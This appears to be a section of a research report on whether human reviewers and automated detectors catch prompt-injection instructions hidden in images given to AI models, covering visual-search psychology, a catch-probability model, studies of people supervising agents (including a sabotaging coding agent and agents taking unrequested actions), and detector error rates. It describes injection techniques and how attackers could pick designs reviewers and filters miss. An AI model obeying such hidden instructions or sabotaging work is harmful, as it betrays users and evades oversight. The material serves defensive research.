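The uninformed test doesn't show how many people noticed the words. All six posts were harmful, so someone who called every post harmful would have scored 100%, and an unfinished sentence may look hostile by itself. Someone could also have read a word and seen no harm in it.

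The informed test measured detection directly, but under very favourable conditions. The letters were large and bold, the unfinished sentence directed viewers to the middle of the image, and the researchers had checked by eye that the words were legible. Every image also contained a word, whereas hidden instructions are rare in real work and people miss rare targets more often. The result shows what four attentive people can do with the right task, not how often a user would notice a line in the margin.

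These words are poorly suited to an attack, since informed people can read them and models mostly can't. Models could become better at reading them, however. Shrinking the images helped, as it did with the images that Zhao and colleagues made, and further training raised a small Qwen model's score on the scene-composition images from 0.5% to 89.3%.

### What the reviewer is asked to do

The two CamHarmTI tests used different people and different questions, so they can't show how much the instructions helped. Hults and colleagues cite a better comparison, based on brain scans of 60 patients with known lesions. Neuroradiologists doing a routine reading missed the lesions in 21 patients. Two radiologists told to look for that kind of lesion missed them in an average of 4.5 patients. The lesions were equally visible to both groups, so what a reviewer is looking for can matter as much as how well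 they can see.

Other results support this. Simons and Chabris describe an early version of the umbrella video in which viewers pressed a key whenever one team made a pass. Only 6 of 28 noticed the woman, but people who watched without a task always did. The people who had piloted the study by Kates and colleagues readily found the inserted sentence when the researchers asked them to look for it.

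Choosing reviewers for their cognitive ability looks less promising. Hults and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 38 articles that found little connection between standard measures of cognitive ability and noticing unexpected objects. Experience may help when the object is relevant to the job. In a simulated traffic stop, 58% of police trainees missed a gun on the dashboard, compared with 33% of experienced officers. Most users and clinicians have no comparable experience with hidden instructions.

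A specific warning can also narrow what a reviewer notices. *But Did You See the Gorilla?* describes a 2010 sequel in which Simons showed a new video to viewers who expected a gorilla. They watched for it so closely that they missed other unexpected events. A reviewer told to check the margins for small text might likewise miss a false equipment readout in the middle of the picture.

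## Why rare targets are missed more often

An auditor who checks images for hidden instructions knows what to look for, unlike a user who misses them through inattentional blindness. But almost every image the auditor opens will be harmless, and people are more likely to miss a target when targets are rare. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect, where prevalence is the share of images that contain a target.

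Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) demonstrated the effect in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*. Volunteers looked for tools in simulated airport baggage screening. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one and 30% when only 1% did, with a rate in between when 10% did. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) found a similar pattern in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*. Their ten participants missed 10% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 19% when 10% did and 31% when 2% did.

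People miss targets even more often when they are extremely rare. In *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches from Airport Scanner, a phone game in which players look for illegal items in luggage. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The relationship was roughly logarithmic, so detection fell by a similar amount with each tenfold drop in frequency. The items also looked different from one another, so rarity may not explain the whole gap.

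### Radiologists and airport screeners

The best evidence from real work comes from breast screening. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe inserted 50 cases with cancer and 50 without into the normal workflow of an urban hospital over nine months. Six radiologists later read all 100 cases in a single session, where half had cancer. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* reports that radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic. They missed far fewer in the later session.

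In Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*, one of the researchers suggests that rarity may account for about half the cancers that screening misses. The article adds that people have little voluntary control over the effect, so telling reviewers their search is important may not help much. But the two readings differed in more than prevalence, since radiologists may take more care in a special session than on an ordinary working day. Fleck and Mitroff cite a large 2003 radiology study that found no significant effect of prevalence on accuracy.

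Airport screeners look for even rarer targets. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect*, cite a rate of one gun per 116,394 screenings. Newly trained US airport officers missed rare threats more often than common ones in a simulation, according to Hadjipanayi, Ludwig and Kent (2023), in *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*. Peltier and Becker (2017), in *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, cite miss rates as high as 95% for baggage screeners. Without a comparison at higher prevalence, though, we can't tell how much rarity contributed to those misses.

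### An easier search

The effect doesn't appear in every task. Nakashima, Kobayashi and colleagues (2013), in *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading*, asked ten radiologists and ten novices to search 2,000 lung images for three kinds of abnormality. Each image appeared for at most one second.

| Abnormality | Share of images | Miss rate, novices | Miss rate, radiologists |
|---|---|---|---|
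| Bulla (an air pocket, harmless on its own) | 40% | 6.7% | 4.3% |
| Ground-glass nodule (sometimes an early cancer) | 8% | 8.7% | 1.7% |
| Cancer | 2% | 11.5% | 1.5% |

The radiologists missed the common, harmless abnormality most often. Nakashima and colleagues suggest that knowing which abnormalities are serious helped the radiologists. The novices' miss rates rose as the targets became rarer, but the differences were not statistically significant, and each novice saw only 40 cancers.

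This search was easy because the abnormalities were black, grey and white circles, all clearly larger than the blood vessels around them. Half of the images contained something to find, so participants had less reason to expect nothing. Eich, Guevara Pinto and Beck (2024), in *The Target Prevalence Effect is Mitigated by Less Resource Demanding Stimuli*, also found a smaller prevalence effect in less demanding searches. An auditor may therefore do well at spotting bold text on a plain margin, however rare it is, and much worse at spotting faint text in the awnings of the market photograph.

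### How rare hidden instructions are

The best figures on how often people plant commands for AI systems come from web pages. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, published in April 2026, searched 1.2 billion web addresses for nearly 4,000 telltale phrases. A review of the matches confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. If hidden instructions were equally common in images, a reviewer who checked 200 images every working day would come across one about every two and a half years.

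The pages belonged to only 285 of 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites), so despite that average, most reviewers would never see an injection and a few would see many. Most of the injections were also not attempts to steal from or spy on anyone. The full collection, which includes some from more targeted searches, has 15,387 injections. About 4,100 were meant to stop AI systems from reusing content, about 3,100 to expose automated visitors, and only 13 to extract confidential data.

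About 87% of the injections were invisible to people viewing the page, mostly because they were in parts of the page that browsers never display. A reviewer looking at the page could not have found those, however common they were.

The survey did not measure how common hidden instructions are in images. Its software searched the text that servers sent, so it could not have found a command drawn in an image's pixels. It would also have missed commands in unfamiliar wording and in most languages other than English, and the researchers describe their count as a lower bound. They also cite a Google report that malicious injections on the web rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

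As with the GitHub figures, the average is a poor estimate of the risk to a particular target, such as a hospital that an attacker has singled out. Even so, the hospital's reviewers will probably have seen thousands of harmless images before a malicious one, and that experience shapes what they expect.

One in 124,000 is over a thousand times rarer than the 1% in the 2005 experiment. No laboratory study uses targets nearly that rare, because a volunteer would have to search for months to encounter a single one. The logarithmic trend from the phone game can't continue indefinitely, since the detection rate would eventually fall below zero.

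### Sensitivity and criterion

A reviewer can miss a hostile image because it looks harmless, or because they have doubts about it but decide not to report it. Signal detection theory separates these two causes. It assumes each image gives the reviewer some amount of evidence that something is wrong, and that the reviewer reports the image if the evidence exceeds a threshold. Hostile images give more evidence on average, but the amount varies, so some harmless images look more suspicious than some hostile ones.

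The d′ and c in the experiments on inattentional blindness come from this theory. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the two averages, in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them, so a higher c means a stricter reviewer. The table shows how the hit rate and false-positive rate change as a reviewer with a d′ of 2 becomes stricter. The hit rate is the share of hostile images that the reviewer reports, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless images that the reviewer reports.

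| | Neutral criterion (c = 0) | Strict criterion (c = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 84% | 50% |
| Miss rate | 16% | 50% |
| False-positive rate | 16% | 2.3% |

The miss rate triples although the reviewer is just as good at telling the images apart.

Strictness is a sensible response to rarity if all errors are equally bad. Among 1,000 images, 10 of them hostile, the neutral reviewer catches about 8 hostile images but wrongly flags 157 harmless ones. The strict reviewer catches 5 and wrongly flags 23. If p is the prevalence, the criterion with the lowest total cost is

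c = (1 ÷ d′) × ln[ ((1 − p) ÷ p) × (cost of a false positive ÷ cost of a miss) ]

At a prevalence of 1%, if misses and false positives are equally harmful, c is 2.3 and the reviewer misses about 90% of the hostile images. If a miss is 99 times as harmful as a false positive, c returns to 0. A reviewer who has learned only that alarms are usually false may therefore require far too much evidence before flagging an image when the danger is as serious as leaked passwords.

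*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) reports that studies consistently find that people require stronger evidence before reporting a target when targets are rare. Studies disagree on whether people's sensitivity also falls.

### Competing explanations

A stricter criterion explains why people look at a rare target and reject it, but often they never look at it. In an eye-tracking study by Peltier and Becker with a prevalence of 10%, participants had not looked at the target in 76% of misses. One explanation is that people who rarely find anything get used to answering "nothing here" and quit searching sooner, after checking less of the picture.

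Becker and colleagues tested in 2024 whether people miss rare targets because they stop searching too early. Some participants watched letters drift across a screen for 24 minutes, with no opportunity to quit, and pressed a key whenever they saw the target. Others searched still pictures. Across both versions, people found 48.4% of the targets when 40% of the six-second periods or pictures contained one, and 43.5% when 10% did. The gap was about the same size in both versions, so early quitting can't be the full explanation.

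Becker and colleagues suggest that people are less ready to pick out a target when targets are rare, perhaps because an object then has to stand out more, or look more like the target, before they inspect it. This could matter for a person watching an agent, who also faces a continuous stream of images.

Fleck and Mitroff proposed that people often see the target but press the wrong key out of habit. In their study, a separate group of ten participants who could correct their previous answer missed 10% of targets at 2% prevalence, compared with 31% for participants who couldn't. But Peltier and Becker report that other researchers failed to replicate this result. Habitual key presses also seem unlikely to explain misses in radiology, where a reader typically spends 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray.

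The newest explanation is boredom. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, June 2026) reports an experiment in which 60 participants each searched 1,420 displays for a letter T among Ls. The T appeared in 10% of the displays for 27 participants and in 50% for the other 33. After a quarter of the searches, the researchers asked participants whether they had been thinking about the search or something else.

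People missed more targets when their minds wandered. On searches that contained a target, people in the low-prevalence group also mind-wandered more often. Once the researchers accounted for mind wandering, prevalence added little to their predictions of who would miss a target.

The paper concludes that rarity causes misses partly through mind wandering and partly in other ways, a weaker claim than the one in its title. Even the link with mind wandering is uncertain. If long runs of empty displays make people's minds wander, the difference between the groups should also have appeared on searches without a target, but there it was too small to distinguish from zero. On searches with a target, the best-fitting statistical model included no link between prevalence and mind wandering. But Dewis and colleagues point out that asking people so often about their thoughts may have kept them more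 focused than they would be at work.

These explanations are compatible, and an auditor might well become stricter, quit earlier and daydream more in the course of the same afternoon.

### Remedies and their costs

Forcing people to slow down has mostly failed to stop them from quitting searches too early. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) review the attempts in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*. Making people wait before answering did not eliminate the effect, and neither did using an eye tracker to show them which areas they hadn't searched. Filming people as they worked improved their detection overall, but they still missed rare targets more often than common ones. Fleck and Mitroff describe another experiment, in which people got "speeding tickets" for answering too fast and still missed many targets.

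The evidence on whether pairs of searchers miss fewer targets is mixed. In one set of experiments, when one person missed a target, the other tended to miss it too. In another, which used imitation mammograms, pairs missed significantly fewer targets than individuals. Adding a second reviewer also roughly doubles the labour.

Hadjipanayi and colleagues tested whether rewards would reduce the low-prevalence effect. Participants searched for several possible targets under time pressure and earned more for finding the rarer ones. This reduced the effect but didn't eliminate it, and earlier studies of rewards had conflicting results. A bonus for finding hidden instructions might also do little to motivate reviewers if most of them never had the chance to earn it.

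Employers could instead choose people who are good at finding rare targets. Peltier and Becker tested 141 students and found that five measures, including working memory and introversion, together explained more than half of the variation in performance. The best single predictor, with a correlation of 0.67, was how well someone found the same target when it was common. That test took 54 searches after some practice, whereas measuring performance on truly rare targets could take thousands.

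#### Adding targets to the queue

The most successful remedies make targets less rare. In an experiment that Chen and Howe describe, people searched 1,000 luggage X-rays, 2% of which contained a target. The researchers inserted ten bursts of 40 extra images, half of them with targets, and gave feedback on those. The participants then missed rare targets no more often than common ones. But they also raised more false alarms, and their sensitivity, or ability to tell images with targets from images without, stayed about the same. The bursts had only made them more willing to report a target. Later studies of professional baggage screeners and of cytologists, who examine cell samples for cancer, found that bursts improved sensitivity as well. The benefit fades within a few dozen images, and the bursts in the first experiment added 40% to the workload.

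Becker and colleagues tested a version that spreads the extra targets throughout the work. In their first experiment, 102 students searched for a T among similar shapes at a prevalence of 10%. The researchers added 50 probe trials to every 250 real ones. Each probe was a search they knew contained a target, and it was followed by feedback. The probes improved detection as much as a burst did, and false alarms stayed below 2.2%. In a later experiment with 81 people, probes raised the detection rate from 68.7% to 74.4%, but participants still missed about a quarter of the targets.

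Probes helped only with targets like the ones they contained. When people looked for both Ts and Os but every probe contained a T, they got better at finding Ts and no better at finding Os. Eye tracking showed that, with probes, people inspected about as many objects as before but looked first at those that resembled the usual probe target, which may explain the difference. Feedback wasn't essential, although it seemed to help with the target that appeared in fewer probes.

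Airports already use a system called Threat Image Projection, which inserts fictitious weapons into X-ray images of real bags and tells the screener immediately after a detection that the threat was not real. Becker and colleagues cite research that found higher detection rates at airports with the system than at those without it, but the performance data are classified.

It is unclear whether such a scheme is better than a second reviewer. Chen and Howe compared the two on artificial images, keeping the total workload equal. In one scheme, two people checked every image. In the other, one person did, and the researchers used the time saved to add enough known targets to raise prevalence from 4% to 44%. In the more realistic of their two experiments, people in the second scheme found more targets but also raised more false alarms, and sensitivity did not convincingly improve. With only 13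 or 14 initial searchers per scheme, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit, but Chen and Howe did not recommend a clinical trial.

A company could plant test images in an auditor's queue in the same way, as long as no model acted on them. The choice of test images would matter a lot, because the auditor might get better only at finding the kinds of hidden content the tests contained.

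## Estimating the chance that a reviewer catches hidden content

A reviewer who looks at the market photograph catches the hidden line only if all four conditions hold. The chance of that is the product of four probabilities:

P(catch) = P(shown) × P(visible | shown) × P(noticed | shown and visible) × P(recognised | shown, visible and noticed)

The bar means "given that". For example, the third factor is the chance that the reviewer notices the line, given that it is on their screen and they could read it if they looked.

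Suppose, for illustration, that the four factors are 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.9. Out of 1,000 photographs with a hidden line, the line reaches the reviewer's screen in 900. The reviewer could read it in 720 of those, notices it in 432 and recognises it as an instruction in 389. The reviewer's chance of catching it is therefore about 39%, although no single factor is below 0.6.

Each factor has to be conditional on the ones before it, or the same failure counts twice. If researchers measured noticing across all 1,000 photographs, they would get only 43%, because nobody notices a line that is missing or illegible. Using 0.43 as the third factor would give a 28% chance of a catch, which is too low.

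The four factors in the formula don't need to be independent, but they all need to describe the same kind of hidden content. For example, a noticing rate from an experiment with a large black gorilla is probably too high for a barely legible line of text.

The next table changes one factor at a time and leaves the other three at their illustrative values.

| Factor | Illustrative value | Chance of a catch if it rises to 1 | Chance of a catch if it falls to 0.1 |
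|---|---|---|---|
| Shown | 0.9 | 43% | 4% |
| Visible | 0.8 | 49% | 5% |
| Noticed | 0.6 | 65% | 6% |
| Recognised | 0.9 | 43% | 4% |

Noticing matters most here because it has the most room to improve. But a low value for any factor can make the overall chance of catching hidden content low. In the Ghostcommit attack, for example, the first factor was close to zero.

The formula covers only what reviewers catch by looking at the image. They can also catch hidden content by noticing that the model's answer or action is odd, and most research on people who supervise agents is about this second route.

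### People supervising agents

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, measured a chain of steps much like the one in the formula. They gave 36 people a coding agent and six short Python tasks each. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the required tests didn't reveal. The researchers traced how far people got through the steps in the 71 such tasks with usable results.

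| Step | Tasks that reached it | Share of the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Checked anything beyond the required tests | 65 | 92% |
| Checked something relevant to the task | 40 | 62% |
| Produced evidence of the defect | 35 | 88% |
| Recognised the defect | 30 | 86% |
| Fixed it | 26 | 87% |

People fixed two more defects by other routes, for a total of 28 out of 71, or 39%. The match with the illustrative figure is a coincidence. The biggest loss came from checking the wrong things. Almost everyone checked something, but many only reran the supplied example or asked the agent to check its own work.

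People were also poor at recognizing when they had failed. In 34 of the 43 tasks where the defect remained, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. An obvious failure seemed to make them more careful, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects immediately after a task with a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Those 11 tasks involved only six people, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

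These participants knew that the tests were incomplete. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) studied people who had less reason to be suspicious. They recruited 303 people to work with compromised agents in nine scenarios, five of which used indirect prompt injection. In one, a hidden note in a CV changed how the agent ranked job candidates. Afterwards, the researchers asked participants whether anything about the agent's output seemed unusual and counted both "yes" and "unsure" as noticing.

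With a single warning at the start, 8.6% of participants noticed something. The rate was 20.0% with a reminder beside every response and 25.0% with an alert that interrupted the work. Only 2.7% of the single-warning group correctly identified the attack, about a third of those who noticed anything.

The interrupting alert looks like the best option, but a product could use it only if something had already detected the problem, because in the study it appeared when the agent's output was suspicious. The paper also gives inconsistent group sizes (about 100 people for each type of warning in one place, and 183, 60 and 60 in another), so it's hard to tell how precise the rates are. Every scenario contained an attack, so the study doesn't show how often people would have been suspicious of an agent that hadn't been attacked.

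Longer, more realistic tasks don't seem to help reviewers. In *Coding With "Enemy"* (2026), more than 100 developers worked with a sabotaging agent on a task that took about five hours, and 94% failed to detect the sabotage.

An agent that asks for approval shows the user each action, but people often approve actions they didn't ask for. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without a software background supervise an agent through 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the user's request. Some participants approved or rejected each action individually. Others first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four types of action, such as spending money.

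The people who set rules blocked only about 40% of the unrequested actions. They had mostly chosen "ask", and then approved the actions when asked. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead, a person had approved 133. The people who decided case by case blocked about 60% and let the rest through, even though the prompts described each action in plain language and more than a third of the actions were unrequested. Some participants may have been happy with the extra actions. But if people approve this many when asked directly, a confirmation prompt is a weak last defence against a hidden instruction.

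A better display of the agent's work may not make people more accurate either. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of people checking the work of an agent that used a web browser, with 12 participants in each. In the first, one participant believed the agent's log, which listed three items added to a food order, although the browser showed only two. The researchers then designed a new display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, by about 0.65 standard deviations, but their accuracy hardly changed. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. With only 12 people, the study could easily have missed a modest gain in accuracy.

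Supervising an agent can also narrow what people look at. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared people who used manipulative web pages themselves with people who watched recordings of an agent using them. The pages contained 16 kinds of manipulation, such as misleading defaults. Watchers avoided 10 kinds more often than people working alone, 2 less often and 4 equally often. (The paper's text reports improvement for 14 kinds, but its table doesn't support this.) For information hidden in places people rarely check, the avoidance rate was 20.0% for people working alone and 33.3% for watchers, but each group had only about ten people.

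The watchers reported noticing slightly fewer manipulations, and several said they had looked only at the item the agent chose. They still did better, partly because they stopped the agent whenever it did something unexpected, such as skipping the terms and conditions. A person can therefore stop an attack without recognising it if the agent's behaviour looks wrong.

### Three reviewers

None of these studies had people check images for hidden commands, so any estimate for a particular reviewer must rely on numbers from other tasks. The table gives a middle value and a range for each factor, assuming the hidden content is a written command near the edge of the image.

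| Reviewer | Shown | Visible | Noticed | Recognised | Chance of a catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User glancing at an upload | 0.8 (0.5–1) | 0.6 (0.3–0.9) | 0.25 (0.1–0.5) | 0.6 (0.3–0.9) | 7% (0.5–41%) |
| Specialist reading a scan for another purpose | 0.95 (0.8–1) | 0.7 (0.3–0.9) | 0.17 (0.05–0.35) | 0.5 (0.2–0.8) | 6% (0.2–25%) |
| Auditor told to look for hidden text | 0.8 (0.5–1) | 0.8 (0.6–0.95) | 0.7 (0.3–0.97) | 0.9 (0.8–1) | 40% (7–92%) |

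The values for "shown" and "recognised" are guesses, except that the user's lower limit of 0.3 for "recognised" matches the share of people in the study by Li, Dai and colleagues who identified the attack after noticing something. The values for "visible" are partly guesses, because researchers have measured how small and faint a letter people can read, but nobody knows which sizes and contrasts attackers will choose.

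Only the values for "noticed" come mainly from measurements, and those were made on other tasks. The user's range is based on the surgical video, in which 8% to 47% of viewers noticed the swab near the edge. The specialist's middle value is the share of radiologists who mentioned the gorilla in the lung scan, which Wolfe reports as 4 out of 24. The auditor's middle value comes from the baggage experiment in which 1% of pictures contained a target. The upper limit comes from the four people who searched for camouflaged words in the CamHarmTI study by Li and colleagues, and the lower limit is close to the detection rate for the rarest items in the phone game.

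The gap between the auditor and the other two is probably real, because it comes mostly from knowing what to look for. The difference between the user and the specialist depends too much on guesses to be meaningful.

The ends of the ranges assume that all four factors are at their worst or best at the same time. That would be unlikely if they varied by chance, but an attacker can lower several at once, for example by writing a small, faint line that reads like a caption. The auditor's estimate also applies only to text. For an adversarial perturbation that looks like camera noise, the chance of recognition could be close to zero.

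### Why a second reviewer adds less than expected

Two reviewers who each catch 39% of hidden lines and miss 61% would catch 63% between them only if their misses were independent. In that case, both would miss the same line 37% of the time (0.61 × 0.61).

Two reviewers who use the same software see the same cropped preview, and text that is too faint for one is often too faint for the other. In the illustrative case, 72% of the lines are both shown and visible. If these are the same lines for every reviewer, each reviewer catches 54% of them (0.6 × 0.9), and two reviewers together catch 79% (1 − 0.46²). That is 57% of all the lines, and adding more reviewers cannot raise the total above 72%.

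Reviewers also tend to look in the same places. A general formula covers every source of shared misses:

P(both miss) = m² + r × m × (1 − m)

Here m is the miss rate of each reviewer and r is the correlation between their misses, from 0 (independent) to 1 (identical).

| Correlation | Caught by at least one of two reviewers |
|---|---|
| 0 | 63% |
| 0.25 (only the display and visibility are shared) | 57% |
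| 0.5 | 51% |
| 1 | 39% |

If the two reviewers' misses have a correlation of 0.5, the second reviewer adds 12 percentage points instead of 24. The 0.5 is a guess, since the correlation for hidden text is unknown. The experiments with pairs of searchers described earlier disagree about how much the two searchers' misses overlap.

These figures also assume that one reviewer's objection is enough to stop an image. This rule adds false alarms, but a majority vote would be worse. If three independent reviewers each catch 39% of the hidden lines, a majority catches only 34%, less than one reviewer alone. Correlation can also make majority voting less accurate, even when people are usually right. In a mathematical model, *Impact of correlated information on pioneering decisions* found that modest correlations in people's information could make a majority of the early deciders less accurate than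 one randomly chosen person.

### Objections to the estimate

The targets in laboratory studies are single objects, such as a gorilla or a weapon, while a hidden command has to be read. This difference could make the estimate too high or too low, since the physicians who read radiology reports spotted an out-of-place sentence far more often than one that fitted in.

Many of the participants were also students or other volunteers, and professionals might do better. But Wolfe notes that when targets were rare, both volunteers and radiologists missed them more often and raised fewer false alarms. Relevant skill can help. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, though the groups had only six and seven people. But Li, Dai and colleagues found that technical professionals noticed compromised agents slightly less often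 than other users.

A more serious objection is that an average doesn't show how often reviewers would catch an attacker who can choose the design. Suppose reviewers catch 70%, 50%, 30% and 6% of the hidden lines in four designs. The average is 39%, but an attacker who has tested all four will use the one with the 6% catch rate. The share of hidden coding defects that were fixed varied about as much, from 8% to 75% depending on the task.

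However, the attacker also needs the model to follow the hidden instructions, so the best text size for an attack depends on the model. In tests by Chen and colleagues, an 8-pixel font cut the success rate on Claude Opus 4.7 from 47% to 7%. Even if reviewers never caught the small text, it would be the attacker's better choice only if they caught more than 85% of the larger text (1 − 7/47). On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the success rate fell only from 85% to 76%, so the threshold is about 11%.

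Time limits and zooming also affect the estimate, sometimes through several factors at once. Zooming in makes small text easier to read but shows less of the picture. If it raises "visible" from 0.8 to 0.95 and lowers "noticed" from 0.6 to 0.5, the chance of a catch stays at about 39%. Extra time lets the reviewer search the rest of the image, but they may not use it that way. People who fixed the hidden coding defects spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, compared with 5.8 minutes for those who didn't. This doesn't prove that the extra time helped, because finding a defect also creates more work.

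### The experiment that would settle it

The main unknown is how often people who aren't expecting hidden instructions miss the ones that work on current models. An experiment could measure this directly by giving the same images to people and models.

The closest study so far is Sun and colleagues' test of faint shapes, although its volunteers were forewarned and its images contained no written commands. For GPT-5.1, one of the AI editors, the researchers reported an average success rate of 30.8% across all the images, including those in which people had spotted the shape. That figure doesn't show how many images got past both the person and the model.

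Testing people and models separately can't show how often a model obeys a hidden command that a reviewer misses. If a model obeys the command in 50% of images and people miss it in 60%, both could happen in anywhere from 10% to 50% of images. The share would be low if the faint text that people miss is also too faint for the model, and high if the model reads it easily.

The injections should be real commands with harmless effects, and researchers should have confirmed that they can work on at least one current model. They should vary in size, contrast, position and wording. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* recorded where each injection appeared in web pages and how it was embedded. A similar catalogue for images would help researchers choose a realistic mix.

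The reviewers should have an ordinary job, such as checking that product photographs match their descriptions, and no warning about hidden text. Each reviewer can take the test only once. Putting a line of hidden text in just one of 1,000 images would make it rare, and that image should appear late, after the reviewer has got used to harmless ones.

If the true catch rate is about 10%, around 400 reviewers looking at a total of 400,000 images could estimate it to within 3 percentage points. Matching the rate of one in 124,000 found on web pages would take about 50 million images, which is unrealistic. Instead, the researchers could give one group a hidden line in every 100 images and another group one in every 1,000, and measure how much the catch rate falls.

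They could also measure each of the four factors separately:

1. Software records exactly what appeared on the reviewer's screen.
2. After the job, the researchers point to the line on the same screen and ask the reviewer to read it.
3. Before pointing it out, they ask whether the reviewer noticed anything unusual, and then whether any image had text near its edge. A control group that saw no hidden text answers the same questions, to show how often people say yes anyway.
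4. They ask anyone who noticed the line what it was for and whom it addressed.

A second group, told in advance to look for hidden instructions, would show how much a warning helps. If several people see each image, the researchers can also measure how much a second reviewer adds. *Face search in CCTV surveillance* (2019) used a method that would suit this, though for a different task. It drew 1,000 random groups of participants for each target and scored each group's majority vote. For hidden instructions, the researchers would also need to score each group under a rule that flags an image if any one member objects.

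## Automated screening of images and its error rates

Software can check every image at full size, including the margins, and it doesn't become less thorough after ten thousand harmless ones. A screening program, or detector, could examine the market photograph before the model does and flag the photograph if it finds an instruction.

A detector can miss a hostile image or flag a harmless one. Its detection rate is the share of hostile images it flags (1 minus the miss rate), and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless images it flags. Both rates are needed to judge a detector, since one that flagged every image would have a perfect detection rate but a false-positive rate of 100%.

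Many of the figures below come from one set of test images. *WAInjectBench* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026; first released in October 2025) collected 2,022 hostile and 948 harmless images of the kind an agent might encounter on the web. Most are screenshots of web pages, and the rest are pictures embedded in such pages. The hostile images come from six published attacks. Some attacks add readable text, such as pop-ups or forum posts, and others change pixels in ways the researchers call imperceptible. The study tested 12 detectors, six for text and six for images.

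### Extracting text and filtering it

One common method uses OCR software to transcribe any text in an image, then a filter to check whether any of it is an instruction to an AI model. The filter may be a list of suspicious phrases, a trained classifier or a language model that outputs yes or no.

A more elaborate filter, known-answer detection, gives a language model a secret random word and tells it to repeat the word while ignoring the text under test. If the model fails to repeat the word, it has presumably followed an instruction in the text, so the filter flags the text. In WAInjectBench, this method caught none of the hostile text.

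Other filters also do badly on screenshots. In *SnapGuard*, Du, Fang and colleagues (2026) used OCR to extract text from the screenshots in a version of the same collection and passed it to five filters. The best of them, PromptArmor, which asks a large language model about the text, caught 29% of the attacks on average. The other four caught between 0% and 7%.

Some of the loss probably happens during OCR. One attack plants instructions in nearly transparent form fields. PromptArmor caught 92% of these instructions when Liu and colleagues gave it the original text, but only 39% when Du and colleagues gave it OCR output. The comparison is rough because the first study tested short passages and the second tested text from whole screenshots.

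Even with perfect OCR, a filter that only reads text would miss instructions that contain no text, such as adversarial perturbations and some commands conveyed through pictures. NVIDIA's *Securing Agentic AI* describes rows of small pictures that a model interpreted as a puzzle and turned into working computer commands.

Filters also depend heavily on wording. Liu and colleagues rewrote the forum posts from one attack so that they kept their purpose but no longer gave an explicit instruction. PromptArmor's detection rate fell from 70% to 36%. (Another table in the study puts the starting rate at 61%.)

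### Bringing out faint text

SnapGuard, the detector that Du and colleagues released in April 2026, tries to recover text that ordinary OCR misses. It copies the screenshot and inverts every nearly white pixel in the copy, which turns a white page black. Pale letters just below the brightness cut-off stay pale and stand out. SnapGuard runs OCR on both versions, combines the results and searches them for phrases that could prompt an action, such as requests for a password or invitations to follow a link.

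Inversion helps only if the letters and the page fall on opposite sides of the cut-off. If both are nearly white, both are inverted, and the difference between them stays just as small.

SnapGuard also measures how varied the picture is, on the theory that injected content makes a page unusually smooth. At each pixel it calculates g, the size of the local change in brightness, and then finds the variance of g over the whole image:

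φ = mean of g² − (mean of g)²

If g is 0, 40, 0 and 40 at four pixels, the mean is 20, the mean of the squares is 800, and φ is 800 − 400 = 400. If g is 20 at all four, φ is 0. SnapGuard treats a very low φ as suspicious.

SnapGuard's detection rate averaged 66% across eight types of attack, ranging from 13% for altered product pictures within a screenshot to 82% for one set of pop-ups and messages. Its false-positive rate was 9% (4% for embedded pictures and 14% for screenshots). It took 1.8 seconds per image, nearly all of it for OCR.

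Each part of the detector improved its detection rate. The rate fell to 57% without the inverted copy and to 49% without the smoothness check. Replacing the search for action phrases with a general language model lowered the rate to 37% and doubled the false positive rate to 18%.

Du and colleagues summarise performance with the F1 score, which is

F1 = 2 × precision × detection rate ÷ (precision + detection rate)

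where precision is the share of flagged images that really are hostile. SnapGuard scored 0.75, and GPT-4o, asked directly about each screenshot, scored 0.71. But GPT-4o caught 55% of the attacks with almost no false positives, so a company that handles mostly harmless images might well prefer it.

SnapGuard may also perform below these averages on the market photograph. Many attacks in the collection alter a large part of the page, which makes them easier to detect. One line of text along the margin of a busy photograph would hardly change φ, because φ is calculated over the whole image.

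### Classifiers and model judges

Developers can also train a detector on examples. It can be either a simple classifier that learns which of an image encoder's vectors tend to come from hostile images, or a whole vision-language model trained to output "yes" or "no" for whether an image is hostile.

Such detectors tend to recognise only the kinds of attack they were trained on. In WAInjectBench, a simple classifier trained on general attacks caught 3% of the hostile images, and a fine-tuned version of LLaVA-1.5, an older open model, caught 21%. Liu and colleagues then retrained the simple classifier on one web attack at a time. Some versions still did poorly on the other attacks, and those that did better flagged up to 20% of harmless screenshots.

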